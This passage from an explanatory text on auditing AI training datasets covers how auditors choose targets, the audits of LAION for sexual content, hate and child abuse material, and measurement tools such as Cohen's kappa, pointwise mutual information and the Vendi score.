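| Overlap with test sets | Text or images | Medium | None | Percentage overlap with each benchmark | Remove overlapping items |
| Hateful symbols | Inferences from images | Not yet possible automatically | Symbol classifier | Share of images with known symbols | Flag |

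Most of the 30 analyses are rated "low" effort, but those ratings are for English-language and Western material, for which more tools exist. Díaz and colleagues expect other material to take longer. The ratings are also three years old, so a team should check them against current tools before ruling out an analysis such as the search for hateful symbols.

Answering nine questions helps a team narrow the list. The first five are what the team plans to deliver, what goal the analyses serve, which development steps the team can still revisit, whether it can change the data, and whether it can run further tests on the model. The other four are whether outsiders will receive the data or the model, what the law or the institution requires, what other fairness concerns the team already has, and what signs of social groups the data contain.

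The answers can change the plan considerably. A new benchmark deserves more scrutiny than a pretraining dataset of the same quality, because researchers will use it to judge many models. A fine-tuning dataset is small and directly shapes the model's behaviour, so a team can justify changing more of it. A team may also have to drop an analysis if the data doesn't show signs of the attribute being studied. Religion and disability, for example, are often invisible in photographs.

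### Why nobody can measure every combination

The number of possible associations grows quickly as attributes are combined. An auditor might describe people using four age bands, three gender categories and six ethnic groups. Since any attribute can be left unspecified, there are 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 possible descriptions, or 139 without the one that specifies nothing. With 25 kinds of content, the auditor has 3,475 associations to examine. Separating the results by ten languages and five periods raises the total to 173,750. At one minute each, reading them would take nearly 2,900 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

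Measuring so many things would create statistical problems that faster computers could not solve. If the auditor applied a conventional 5 per cent significance test to just the 3,475 associations, and no real differences existed, about 174 would look significant by chance. Many of the finer categories would also contain too few items to support any conclusion.

Díaz and colleagues therefore advise auditors to go from the general to the specific. An auditor first asks whether the data depict people and what proportion is sensitive, then how often different groups appear with sensitive content, and finally about narrower combinations. They also prioritize analyses of age, gender and racial or ethnic identity, and of how these are associated with sensitive content. In the imaginary audit, that would mean comparing 13 groups across sexual, violent and offensive content, which gives a manageable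 39 associations.

This approach can miss problems that broad categories conceal. For example, older women might appear mostly in demeaning contexts even if women overall and older people overall do not. An auditor with a specific reason to suspect this should check it directly, even if the general results look reassuring. The priority list also will not suit every project. A team building a system for India may well need to put caste before some of the listed identities. Díaz and colleagues provide no definitive list of groups, because the important social categories differ between places and change over time.

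The demonstrations of the framework, on C4 and LAION-400M, use hypothetical teams and only a few analyses each. They show how to use the framework, but not whether real teams would choose better targets with it than without it.

### Targets beyond the portrayal of people

SoUnD covers some technical and privacy concerns, but a general audit needs a wider list of candidates.

**Privacy.** Web data contain a lot of personal information. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites a study by Matic and colleagues in which a classifier put 155 million of one billion web addresses from Common Crawl in categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive. Díaz and colleagues note that personal information in a dataset is not always a problem, since a public official's name, for example, can be harmless. An auditor needs to consider whether the person it describes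 expected the information to be public and whether a model could reproduce it.

**Consent and licensing.** A photograph does not show whether its subject agreed to publication, and a paragraph copied from a book may carry no copyright notice. Auditors need records of the material's source, which outsiders often lack. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They found that outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly than developers did, but only developers could report authoritatively on provenance. In interviews, developers said such disclosures had low priority unless they helped with product adoption or legal compliance. An outside auditor may do better to measure something visible in the data and ask the developer for provenance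 records.

**Illegal content.** An auditor checking for child sexual abuse material needs a method that finds individual items, because even one confirmed item requires action. Estimating how common the material is, as an auditor would for most other targets, is not enough, even if the estimate shows that the dataset probably contains very little.

**Duplicates and test-set overlap.** A model is more likely to memorise repeated items, which wastes training and can expose private information. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that nearly 30 per cent of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, consists of duplicates, or about 700 million image-text pairs. Overlap with test sets, which Dodge and colleagues found in C4, matters to a developer choosing between models but probably not to a charity concerned about exploitation.

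**Deliberate tampering.** Someone may plant or alter items to change a model's behaviour. Datasets of links are particularly vulnerable, because whoever controls a web address can replace the image there after the dataset's creators have checked it. LAION (2024) reports that, after research on such attacks, it computed a digital fingerprint for each image in LAION-5B in early 2023. Users can compare a downloaded image with its fingerprint to see whether the file has changed since then, but this cannot reveal earlier tampering.

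**Hazardous knowledge.** Some text could help a reader make a weapon or break into a computer system. This category is hard to define because much of the same text is useful to doctors, chemists and security engineers. A model may also combine individually harmless facts into something hazardous. An auditor needs specialists' advice on which information would significantly help an attacker, because counting documents about viruses or explosives would mostly find ordinary science and news.

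**Machine-generated text.** A developer may want to know how much of a dataset came from other models or from automatic translation. Díaz and colleagues suggest looking at the websites that contribute the most text, which is how Dodge and colleagues noticed the machine-translated patents in C4. Publication dates are another rough clue, because chatbots produced far less of the web before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Neither method reliably identifies individual items, but both take little effort and can show whether a closer look is worthwhile.

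### Nearly 800 measures and little help in choosing

An auditor might hope to avoid this work by adopting measures from the research literature, which contains many. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 791 measures, taken from 257 papers that were selected from 1,618 screened. Most of the 257 date from 2017 to 2023. The dataset groups the measures under 11 ethical principles and records how each one works, which part of an AI system it assesses and what kind of harm it might indicate.

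The measures are very unevenly distributed across principles. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) counts 367 for fairness, 167 for transparency, 112 for privacy and 84 for trust. The other seven principles together have 79: freedom and autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility. A few measures count towards more than one principle.

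Dataset auditors have fewer options than these totals suggest. Only 128 of the measures assess data or other inputs, and 71 of those concern privacy. Of the 104 measures linked to representational harm, such as stereotyping or the omission of a group, about 20 assess data. Every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy concerns how people interact with a system's output. So an auditor who worries that a training dataset degrades the people in it will have to use a measure from another principle or devise one.

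Even where the collection offers many measures, a team has to decide for itself which to use. It could choose among hundreds of fairness measures and still not know whether the publisher's main problem is pornography or pictures of scientists. Only 213 of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for judging the result, and few papers discussed where to set a threshold. The best-known threshold, which comes from selection decisions, is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most advantaged group's. It is hard to see how this would apply to counts of how often web pages mention each of two religions.

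Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a dataset, to a harm that users later experienced. This is the most serious gap for anyone choosing what to measure, because an auditor cannot assume that the most popular measures track the most important harms. The measures can still be useful. For example, counting the private addresses in a dataset can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

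The dataset covers published measures and does not show which ones companies use most. The researchers searched mainly computing literature and stopped collecting in early 2024, so they may have missed newer work and measures from the social sciences. They also tried 20 versions of their search for fairness but only five for responsibility. They say this was because some searches needed more refinement than others, but the difference could still have affected the totals. However, the gap between 367 fairness measures and a handful for dignity is so large that uneven searching probably doesn't explain all of it.

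If auditors choose only from readily available measures, their audits will miss what the literature doesn't cover. This is another reason to rank harms before comparing tools. A team can then see when an important target has no good measure, and decide whether to develop one, study a small sample by hand or tell the decision-maker that the question remains open.

### What auditors looked for in LAION

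LAION's datasets show how much the choice of target matters, because several groups have examined them with different concerns in mind.

LAION-400M came with a search page, and users soon complained that harmless queries returned pornographic or violent images. In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues searched it for words such as "Asian", "Nigerian" and "aunty". The results included images from pornographic websites and explicit scenes of rape. Other searches, such as "CEO" and "terrorist", returned results the researchers considered stereotyped.

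The fault could have been in the search tool instead of the data, so the researchers also searched the captions of all 414 million entries for "desi" (a term for people and things from South Asia), "Latina" and "nun". Of the 34,516 entries containing "desi", 34.1 per cent also had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or web address. The figures were 28.2 per cent for "Latina" and 16.4 per cent for "nun". The list included ambiguous words such as "hot" and "adult", so these figures are not rates of pornography, but they suggest that the fault was not only in the search tool.

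LAION had estimated that less than 1 per cent of the dataset was "not safe for work". Even if that estimate is correct, the findings are just as worrying. The flagged entries for all three words come to about 25,000, or 0.006 per cent of the dataset, so an auditor who measured only the overall share of sexual content would hardly notice them. To see the problem clearly, an auditor has to measure the association between sexual content and particular groups of people.

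Two years later, Birhane and colleagues chose instead to measure whether hateful text becomes more common as a dataset grows. They ran a classifier on samples of captions, 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. The share it flagged as hateful was up to about 0.6 per cent in the smaller dataset and 0.7 per cent in the larger one. They reported an overall relative increase of nearly 12 per cent. Some hateful captions remained after they removed pairs with unsafe images.

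The comparison cannot show that size caused the increase. LAION had also relaxed its requirement for how well captions had to match images, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have drawn on lower-quality parts of the web. The result is still useful to developers because it contradicts the hope that bad material will matter less in a larger dataset. Because the classifier was trained to detect misogyny and racism, the audit may have missed hatred of other groups, such as disabled people.

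Neither of these audits compared LAION's images with records of known child abuse material. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory did so for LAION-5B. Thiel had worked on child safety before, as an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* recounts, and that experience probably influenced the choice of target. In December 2023, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known abuse images, along with new candidates that outside parties then verified. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

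The researchers mainly compared image fingerprints with those in databases that child-protection organisations maintain. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they did not view abuse content. They reported the web addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian organisation confirmed matches where it could.

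LAION (2023) says it had built filters for child sexual abuse material before releasing its datasets. It had also acknowledged the filters' limits. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes its earlier reply to a researcher that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION had chosen the right target, but its method wasn't sensitive enough to find the remaining cases.

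After withdrawing its datasets, LAION produced the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, using fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel. It compared these with its own stored fingerprints, so it could remove matches without opening any links. LAION reports removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's investigation had identified as live, and believes most of the others were already dead. It also removed many millions of other pairs as a precaution, and offers a stricter version without most of the sexual content.

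LAION reasonably describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to suspected abuse material known to its partners, but that figure does not cover uncatalogued material in the dataset. Thiel's new candidates show that the existing lists were incomplete. LAION concludes that current filters are not reliable enough on their own and recommends that anyone building a web-scale dataset obtain lists from specialist organisations.

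LAION also objects to how it learned of the findings. It says Bloomberg told it about the report one day before publication, although the Stanford researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. With earlier notice, it could have withdrawn the data sooner. Auditors looking for something this serious should therefore decide beforehand whom they will alert if they find it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION for significant improvements in the new release.

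Human Rights Watch was concerned about the use of children's personal pictures without their knowledge. A check for known abuse images would not find ordinary family photographs used in this way. *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected AI Misuse* (2024) reports finding photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's data. The organisation warned that models trained on such pictures could help people make realistic fakes of other children. LAION says it received 399 links from Human Rights Watch and could confirm private information in only some of them, but removed all that matched its data.

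Later researchers have tried to make new questions easier to answer. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes detailed annotations of the people in the entire dataset, whereas many earlier audits covered only a subset or a single topic, such as occupations. Other auditors can use the annotations to study associations that the original team did not examine, but they will still depend on that team's choice of what to record about each person.

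### Finding what nobody thought to look for

This history supports an objection that Sara Hooker raised in 2021. As Díaz and colleagues summarise it, auditors must decide in advance which features of a dataset to evaluate, and their own biases influence that decision. They may then find only the problems they had in mind. Hooker also pointed out that some bias comes from how developers design, train or compress a model, so even a perfect audit of the data would miss that bias.

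Auditors have three main ways to respond. One is to read a sample of the data without a fixed list of concerns, which works well for common problems. If a property affects 1 per cent of items, someone who reads 300 items chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Early users of LAION's search page did something similar. They had no audit plan, but they came across pornography while searching for everyday words, before researchers had measured the problem.

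Auditors need to decide in advance what to look for when a problem is rare, hard to recognise, or visible only across many items. The 1,008 links in Thiel's investigation amount to about one in every 5.8 million entries in LAION-5B. A random sample of a million images would most likely have contained none of them, and nobody could lawfully or humanely ask staff to look for such images by eye. Readers can also fail to recognise what they see, such as a regional slur they do not know. And someone reading one item at a time would not notice a slight difference in how often two groups appear as doctors.

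The team can also consult the people a system could harm. The patrollers in the poaching project knew about attacks that were missing from the data, and members of a community may recognise insults or stereotypes that outsiders overlook. Consultation is therefore most useful early on, when the team is listing harms. But participants can only discuss risks they know about, and the children in LAION's data had no reason to suspect that their photographs were there. A search tool would let people check whether their photographs are in a dataset, but it could also help strangers find those people, so its operator would need to control access.

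How useful consultation is also depends on whom the team invites and whether it acts on their answers. Examples such as the poaching project show that consultation can reveal missing information, but not how often it does or which form works best. A team that can do only a few interviews should probably speak to people facing the most severe harms on its list and ask them what the list leaves out.

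Auditors can also use a model's errors to decide what to measure. Hooker suggests using compression, which makes a model smaller by removing or simplifying some of its internal numbers. A compressed model may perform nearly as well overall but make more mistakes on unusual examples. The auditor can then examine the most affected examples for a common feature, such as poor lighting or an under-represented group, without having to name that feature in advance.

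This method is the most direct reply to Hooker's objection, but it finds only problems that cause errors. A model that memorises someone's address has learned its data accurately, so the method would not flag the problem. A model that reproduces a common stereotype may also score well, because the stereotype helps it predict the captions. The method cannot examine items absent from both the training and the test data. It also requires a trained model, although a small trial model could give a developer some warning before the main training run.

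The team still has to choose what to measure, but these responses can help it correct some bad choices. A practical plan would spend most of the budget on the ranked targets and the rest on unplanned reading, interviews and a trial model. If these reveal a serious new concern, the team can add it to the list and rerank the targets.

Auditors should also publish a list of what they considered measuring but did not. Readers of such a list for LAION-5B could have learned that nobody had yet checked its images against the records of child-protection organisations. Someone with contacts at those organisations might then have checked them before December 2023.

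## Turning a concept into a measurement

An auditor can count some targets directly. For example, a short program can find every pair of identical files in a dataset. But nobody can observe toxicity, diversity or stereotyping without first deciding what would count as a sign of them. Social scientists call such concepts constructs. The procedure that turns a construct into a number is its operationalisation, and a proxy is an observable feature that stands in for the construct.

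*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms attributed to unfair computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. One of its examples is American software for choosing patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a proxy. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with better access, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still choose the wrong patients. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

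Most of the cases Jacobs and Wallach discuss are systems that score people, but the same problem can occur with datasets. C4's word list, for example, was a poor proxy for offensive language.

### From a concern to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have worked on for decades. They separate four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is the explicit definition chosen for one purpose, including its observable signs. The instruments are the guidelines, classifiers and calculations that produce the numbers, and the measurements are the numbers themselves. Wallach and colleagues apply this framework to language model output, with text that demeans social groups as their main example, but it works equally well for text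 in a training dataset.

Suppose a charity is building an advice chatbot for disabled people and has to decide which web forums to include in its training data. The team worries that some forums demean disabled people, but at first its members probably mean different things by "demean". One is thinking of slurs, another of pity, and a third of posts that describe disabled relatives as a burden.

The team therefore writes a definition. Wallach and colleagues draw theirs from research in fields such as social psychology and linguistics, which identifies recurring patterns like comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The charity might add slurs, and would then have to say whether a slur counts when the writer is quoting someone else. It would also have to decide whether to include posts that call disabled people "inspirational", which Wallach and colleagues give as an example of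 a pattern a team could overlook.

Next, the team chooses how to find and count these patterns. It could ask linguists, disabled readers or paid crowdworkers to mark them. Crowdworkers usually cost least but need more training. Whoever does the work needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to show where the guidelines are unclear.

The final sum also depends on whether the audit counts posts or patterns. For example, one forum of 1,000 posts might have ten demeaning posts with one pattern in each, while another of the same size has two demeaning posts with ten patterns in each. The first forum is five times worse by share of posts (1 per cent against 0.2 per cent), but the second is twice as bad by number of patterns. If the charity plans to remove demeaning posts one by one, it should probably use the share of posts, because that is the share it would lose.

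Writing the definition before choosing the instruments lets more people take part. A disabled reader can dispute a list of patterns without understanding the code that searches for them. Wallach and colleagues say machine-learning researchers often skip this step. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests of stereotyping in language models, whose creators gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

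Some developers say they already think about their assumptions and have no time for a formal procedure. Wallach and colleagues reply that a team that has thought about its assumptions can write them down quickly, and may discover others. This is persuasive for a contested concept such as demeaning text, but less so for counting duplicates, which needs only a one-sentence definition.

### Would the same measurement come out twice?

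A reliable measurement gives similar results when someone repeats it on something that has not changed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on using language models as judges, draws on measurement theory to separate random errors, which make a measurement unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. Bathroom scales that always read three kilograms too heavy are reliable but invalid.

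The simplest check is to repeat the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the model was probably measuring something else. The charity could ask its annotators to label the same posts again after a month, without seeing their earlier answers.

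A test of whether a measurement is reliable should use a saved copy of the forum posts, because a live forum changes. *Position* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), a study of datasets whose creators call them diverse, points out that an election can alter the language on Reddit. An auditor who collects new posts and gets a different result can't tell whether the method is unreliable or the forum has changed.

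The charity can also check whether different annotators agree, but the raw percentage is misleading when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 posts and each marks 20 as demeaning, but only ten of these are the same posts. They agree on 980 posts, or 98 per cent, mainly because nearly all the posts are harmless. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

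kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 2 per cent of the posts at random would agree on about 96.1 per cent of them. Kappa is therefore (0.980 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This describes two people who agree on only half of what each has marked much better than the raw agreement of 98 per cent does.

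Agreement can be low even when the work is good. If the charity wants to know how differently disabled readers react to a post, their disagreement is part of what it needs to measure.

### Is it measuring the right thing?

Validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree, and they describe seven kinds of evidence for it. All seven can be applied to the charity's forums.

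Face validity means that the results look plausible. The team could check this by reading the 50 highest-scoring posts, since a program that searches for comparisons between disabled people and animals might well have flagged a thread about guide dogs.

To have content validity, a measurement has to cover the whole concept and nothing else. The team should find out whether people disagree about what the concept means, as they may with "inspirational". It should also check that it has chosen the right signs. A list of signs of hate speech, for example, would be incomplete without slurs. The team should also check how it combines the signs, because a simple count treats a clumsy joke and a call for violence as equally serious, and the team may not think they are.

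Convergent validity means agreement with another trusted measure of the same construct. The charity could ask disabled readers to judge several hundred posts and compare their verdicts with the program's. But the second measure must be good. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which may agree closely because they all use arrests as a proxy for crime and so share the same errors.

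Discriminant validity is evidence that the measurement is not capturing some other construct. If the charity's scores are almost identical to scores for general hostility, the program is probably detecting anger. It could then give a high score to a wheelchair user's furious post about a broken lift, which is hostile but demeans nobody.

Predictive validity means that the scores predict something related that was not used to calculate them, such as whether a moderator later deleted the post. The patient-selection model failed a test of this kind because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. Hypothesis validity is similar, and means that the scores support what people already have good reason to believe about the construct. If unmoderated forums score as the most respectful, the charity should check for a mistake before reporting that as a finding. Jacobs and Wallach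 acknowledge that these two kinds of validity are not always easy to tell apart.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurement. If the charity deletes every post above a certain score, it may lose posts in which disabled people describe abuse they have suffered, because those posts repeat the insults. These consequences matter to validity because an audit exists to inform a decision, and a score accurate enough for comparing forums may be unsuitable for deleting posts.

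A small team may not manage all seven checks. It could catch many of the worst errors by reading high-scoring and low-scoring posts, then comparing the program's scores on a random sample with independent human judgements. The low-scoring posts show what the program has missed. A team should do more if the stakes are higher, and should repeat the checks when it uses the program on a different kind of text.

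### Checking a stated licence against the original

Auditors can sometimes compare a proxy with the thing it stands for, though not when measuring something like the toxicity of a web page, whose true value nobody can look up. For example, websites that host datasets usually display a licence beside each one, and developers often rely on it. But the uploader may have copied the dataset from somewhere else, so the displayed licence is only a proxy for the terms the original creators set. To test it, an auditor traces the dataset back to its first release and compares the displayed licence with the original terms.

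Díaz and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Longpre and colleagues that examined the licensing and use of more than 1,800 datasets.

An auditor should report each kind of error separately as well as the overall error rate, because different errors can have different consequences. Suppose an auditor traces 200 datasets and finds that the displayed licence is correct for 140, missing for 40 and too permissive for 20. The proxy is right 70 per cent of the time. A missing licence will make a careful company investigate, but one that wrongly permits commercial use may lead the company to break the creators' terms without knowing it.

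Even a dataset's original licence can be misleading, because someone who collected articles from the web can attach a permissive licence to the collection without having the right to license the articles. Tracing the licence shows which terms the dataset's creators chose, but a lawyer may still have to decide whether they had the right to grant them.

### Five families of measurement

Auditors can adapt existing measures for many targets. *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) sorts a wide range of these measures into five families. The table gives an example from each family and a way an auditor might use it.

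| Family | What it describes | Example | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two items or collections are | The number of single-character edits that turn one text into another | Finding near-duplicates |
| Density | How tightly items cluster | An item's average similarity to other items | Finding unusual items |
| Diversity | How varied a collection is | The number of different words divided by the total number of words | Comparing possible sources |
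| Tendency | Typical values and their spread | Average document length | Spotting pages that a program extracted badly |
| Association | How strongly two things go together | Pointwise mutual information | Looking for stereotypes |

The five families overlap, since density is often calculated from distances. Mitchell and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they mention measures of duplication, readability and noise that fit none of the families.

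Many measures of a dataset depend on a separate model. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so it depends on both the model and the text. Scores from different models are not comparable, and any bias in the model affects the score. A model trained on little Scots may assign high perplexity to a well-written Scots page, which an auditor could mistake for a sign of poor quality.

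Mitchell and colleagues warn that numbers can end up being used for something other than their original purpose, and can make a subjective judgement look objective. In their example, a school test score measures how a pupil did on one task, but people use it to judge the pupil's general ability, often without considering class size or other circumstances. They recommend publishing the definition and assumptions with every measurement.

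They connect their work to Sambasivan and colleagues' call for measures of "goodness-of-data". However, measures based only on a dataset's contents cannot show what is missing from it, such as the unrecorded poaching attacks.

### Measuring an association

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) ÷ ( p(x) × p(y) ) ]

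Here p(x) is the share of documents that contain a term, p(y) is the share about a topic, and p(x, y) is the share that contain the term and are about the topic. Suppose that, in a collection of a million documents, 1 per cent contain a term for a religious group, 2 per cent are about crime, and 0.1 per cent contain the term and are about crime. If the term and the topic were unrelated, they would occur together in about 200 documents, which is 1 per cent of 2 per cent of a million. They occur together in 1,000, five times as many. The logarithm of 5 to base 2 is about 2.3, so the PMI is about 2.3 bits. A PMI of zero would mean no association, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of the observed count to the expected count.

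That ratio is easy to misread. Of the 10,000 documents that mention the group, 1,000 are about crime, so 90 per cent are not. The ratio also counts documents the same way whether they accuse members of the group or report attacks on them, so an auditor has to read some of the 1,000 to find out which kind they are.

Rare pairs are a bigger problem. Suppose another term appears in only one of the million documents, another topic appears in ten, and the document with the term is one of those ten. The number of documents expected to contain both by chance is 0.00001, so the observed number is 100,000 times as high and the PMI is 16.6 bits. In a list sorted by PMI, this coincidence would rank far above the association involving the thousand documents about crime, even though it depends on a single document.

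*Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) recommends normalised PMI for finding biases in large image collections with many labels. Normalised PMI divides PMI by −log₂ p(x, y), which gives a score between −1 and 1 and makes common and rare pairs easier to compare. It doesn't solve the problem here, because the pair that occurs once still scores 0.83, while the crime association scores about 0.23. A better safeguard is to ignore pairs below a minimum count, say 50 documents, and to publish the counts beside the scores.

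### Claims of diversity

Dataset builders who call their datasets diverse mean very different things by it. Zhao and colleagues examined 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse in papers published up to September 2022. Diversity could refer to clothing, weather, ethnicity, verbs or the annotators' personalities. Even teams that meant the same thing sometimes measured it differently. One dataset with "diverse" weather used nine weather categories and another used three.

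Zhao and colleagues found that only 52.9 per cent of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. They give no figure for how many defined diversity, but found that clear definitions were often missing. Some builders treated size as evidence of diversity. Others, 48.5 per cent, tested a model on the new dataset. A high score does not show that the data are diverse, because a model can get one by learning a shortcut. In an early dataset of questions about pictures, a model could often succeed by answering "yes" to any question that began "Do you see a", without using the picture.

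Zhao and colleagues selected papers that mentioned diversity or bias in their abstracts, so the sample is not typical of all datasets. If anything, one would expect those authors to define the term more carefully than others.

One way to put a number on diversity is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology. The user first chooses a way of rating the similarity of any two items, usually from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For n items, these ratings form an n-by-n table, K. Dividing the table by n and calculating its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The score is:

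Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

The result is an "effective number" of different items, which is 1 for a hundred identical pictures and 100 for a hundred pictures with nothing in common. If a collection has 50 copies of a cat picture and 50 of a dog picture, and the two pictures have a similarity of zero, the nonzero eigenvalues are the two shares, 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is 2. With 90 cats and 10 dogs, the score falls to about 1.4 because the collection is closer to having only one kind of picture.

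*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants of the Vendi Score that give rare items more or less weight. An auditor who cares about small groups would choose a variant that gives rare items more weight, while one looking for duplicates would choose a variant that gives rare items less.

A dataset's Vendi score depends on how similarity is rated. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) calculated three Vendi scores for each of nine sets of handwritten digits, some of which they had thinned, thickened or otherwise distorted. The thickened digits were the least diverse of the nine sets when they compared the images pixel by pixel, but the most diverse when they compared the directions of the edges in each image. Both results are valid, so nobody can say how diverse a dataset is without first deciding what kind of difference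 matters.

Sourget and colleagues also tested whether diversity scores could identify the best training data. They divided a Spanish collection of chest X-rays by the patient's sex and by scanner, and trained models to detect a collapsed lung. The three Vendi scores agreed better with each other than they had for the digits, but none predicted the models' accuracy well. The women's X-rays had the highest pixel-based score, yet the model trained on them did worse than the one trained on the men's. This is weak evidence against the score, because there were only five training sets, and the women's had 110 cases against 196 in the men's, a difference that could explain the gap by itself.

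The Vendi score can also fall when items move further apart. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) propose that any diversity measure should rise when items move further apart, rise when something new replaces a duplicate, and not jump when the data changes slightly. They found no existing measure with all three properties. In one of their examples, moving one of three points on a circle away from the other two lowers the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916. The example uses cosine similarity, which can be negative, and with it two exactly opposite items get the same Vendi score as two identical ones.

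Simpler measures have worse faults. For example, the average distance between 16 points in a square is greatest when they sit in four piles at the corners, leaving the rest of the square empty. Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures with all three properties, but both are too slow to compute in practice. An auditor can still use the Vendi score to compare sources, as long as the similarity rating suits the purpose and a second rating gives the same ranking of sources.

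### Female and male pronouns in C4

A simple count also needs interpretation. In one demonstration, Díaz and colleagues imagine a product team checking C4 for gender bias before building a new dataset from it. They counted just under 50 million female pronouns ("she", "her", "hers") and about 80 million male ones ("he", "him", "his"), so about 38 per cent were female. They did not count nonbinary pronouns because they could not reliably distinguish singular from plural "they".

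The figure shows that male pronouns were more common among those counted. It does not show that 38 per cent of the people in C4 are women, because a single biography can use "he" hundreds of times. It also does not measure how the text portrays women or how many of its authors were women, and it leaves out people whom the text calls "they". If C4 had 10 million uses of singular "they", counting them would lower the female share to 36 per cent without changing the ratio of female to male pronouns.

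The counts look surprisingly low. Dodge and colleagues count 156 billion tokens in C4, so 130 million pronouns would be about one token in 1,200. Ordinary English uses these words far more often. Díaz and colleagues mention that, for simplicity, they kept only the 20 most distinctive tokens in each document, but it is unclear whether they counted pronouns from those lists. If they did, the 38 per cent describes documents in which a pronoun is unusually prominent, rather than the share of all pronouns. A check of face validity should raise this kind of question before anyone rebalances a dataset.

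Whether 38 per cent is too low depends on the baseline. It is low compared with the population, which is about half female. An auditor could instead compare it with another web dataset, to learn whether C4 is unusual, or with the text that the finished product will handle. A collection of parliamentary history would have few female pronouns even if its authors had been fair, because parliaments excluded women for centuries.

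The first baseline suits a team that wants a model to mention women and men equally often, and the last suits one that wants it to reflect the historical record. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about measuring fairness are really disputes about values, which people should debate openly instead of hiding them in the mathematics. The team should likewise explain why it chose its baseline.

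### Setting the threshold beforehand

The same demonstration shows what can happen without a threshold. Díaz and colleagues also counted words such as "woman", "girl", "man" and "boy". They report that these terms show "a similar skew" to the pronouns, but when they discuss what to do, they suggest that the "more balanced representation of gender terms" may lessen the effects of the pronoun imbalance. Both descriptions could be true if the terms lean the same way but less strongly. Still, a team would have more reason to act on the first description than on the second, and the plan has no rule for choosing between them.

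A team could have settled this before counting, for example by deciding to flag the dataset if female words made up less than 45 per cent of either the pronouns or the nouns. Female words made up 38 per cent of the pronouns, so the team would have flagged the dataset whatever the nouns showed. The team could then have discussed how to respond.

Setting a threshold also makes a team specify its measurements in advance. Díaz and colleagues write that they did not calculate the average toxicity of documents containing gender terms, but then report that this average was generally low and was highest for "transsexual". They do not describe the classifier used to measure toxicity, so a reader cannot tell whether the documents containing that word were hostile or the classifier scored the word itself as toxic.

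Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and is best treated as provisional. Nobody knows at what percentage a shortage of female pronouns begins to harm a model's users, and Díaz and colleagues deliberately avoid linking particular distributions to particular harms. Setting a threshold before the audit is still useful, because a team that waits for the result can always find a reason to call it acceptable, especially when the launch date is close. If tests of a trained model later show that 45 per cent was too strict, the team can change the threshold for the next audit and record why.

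### When the categories themselves change

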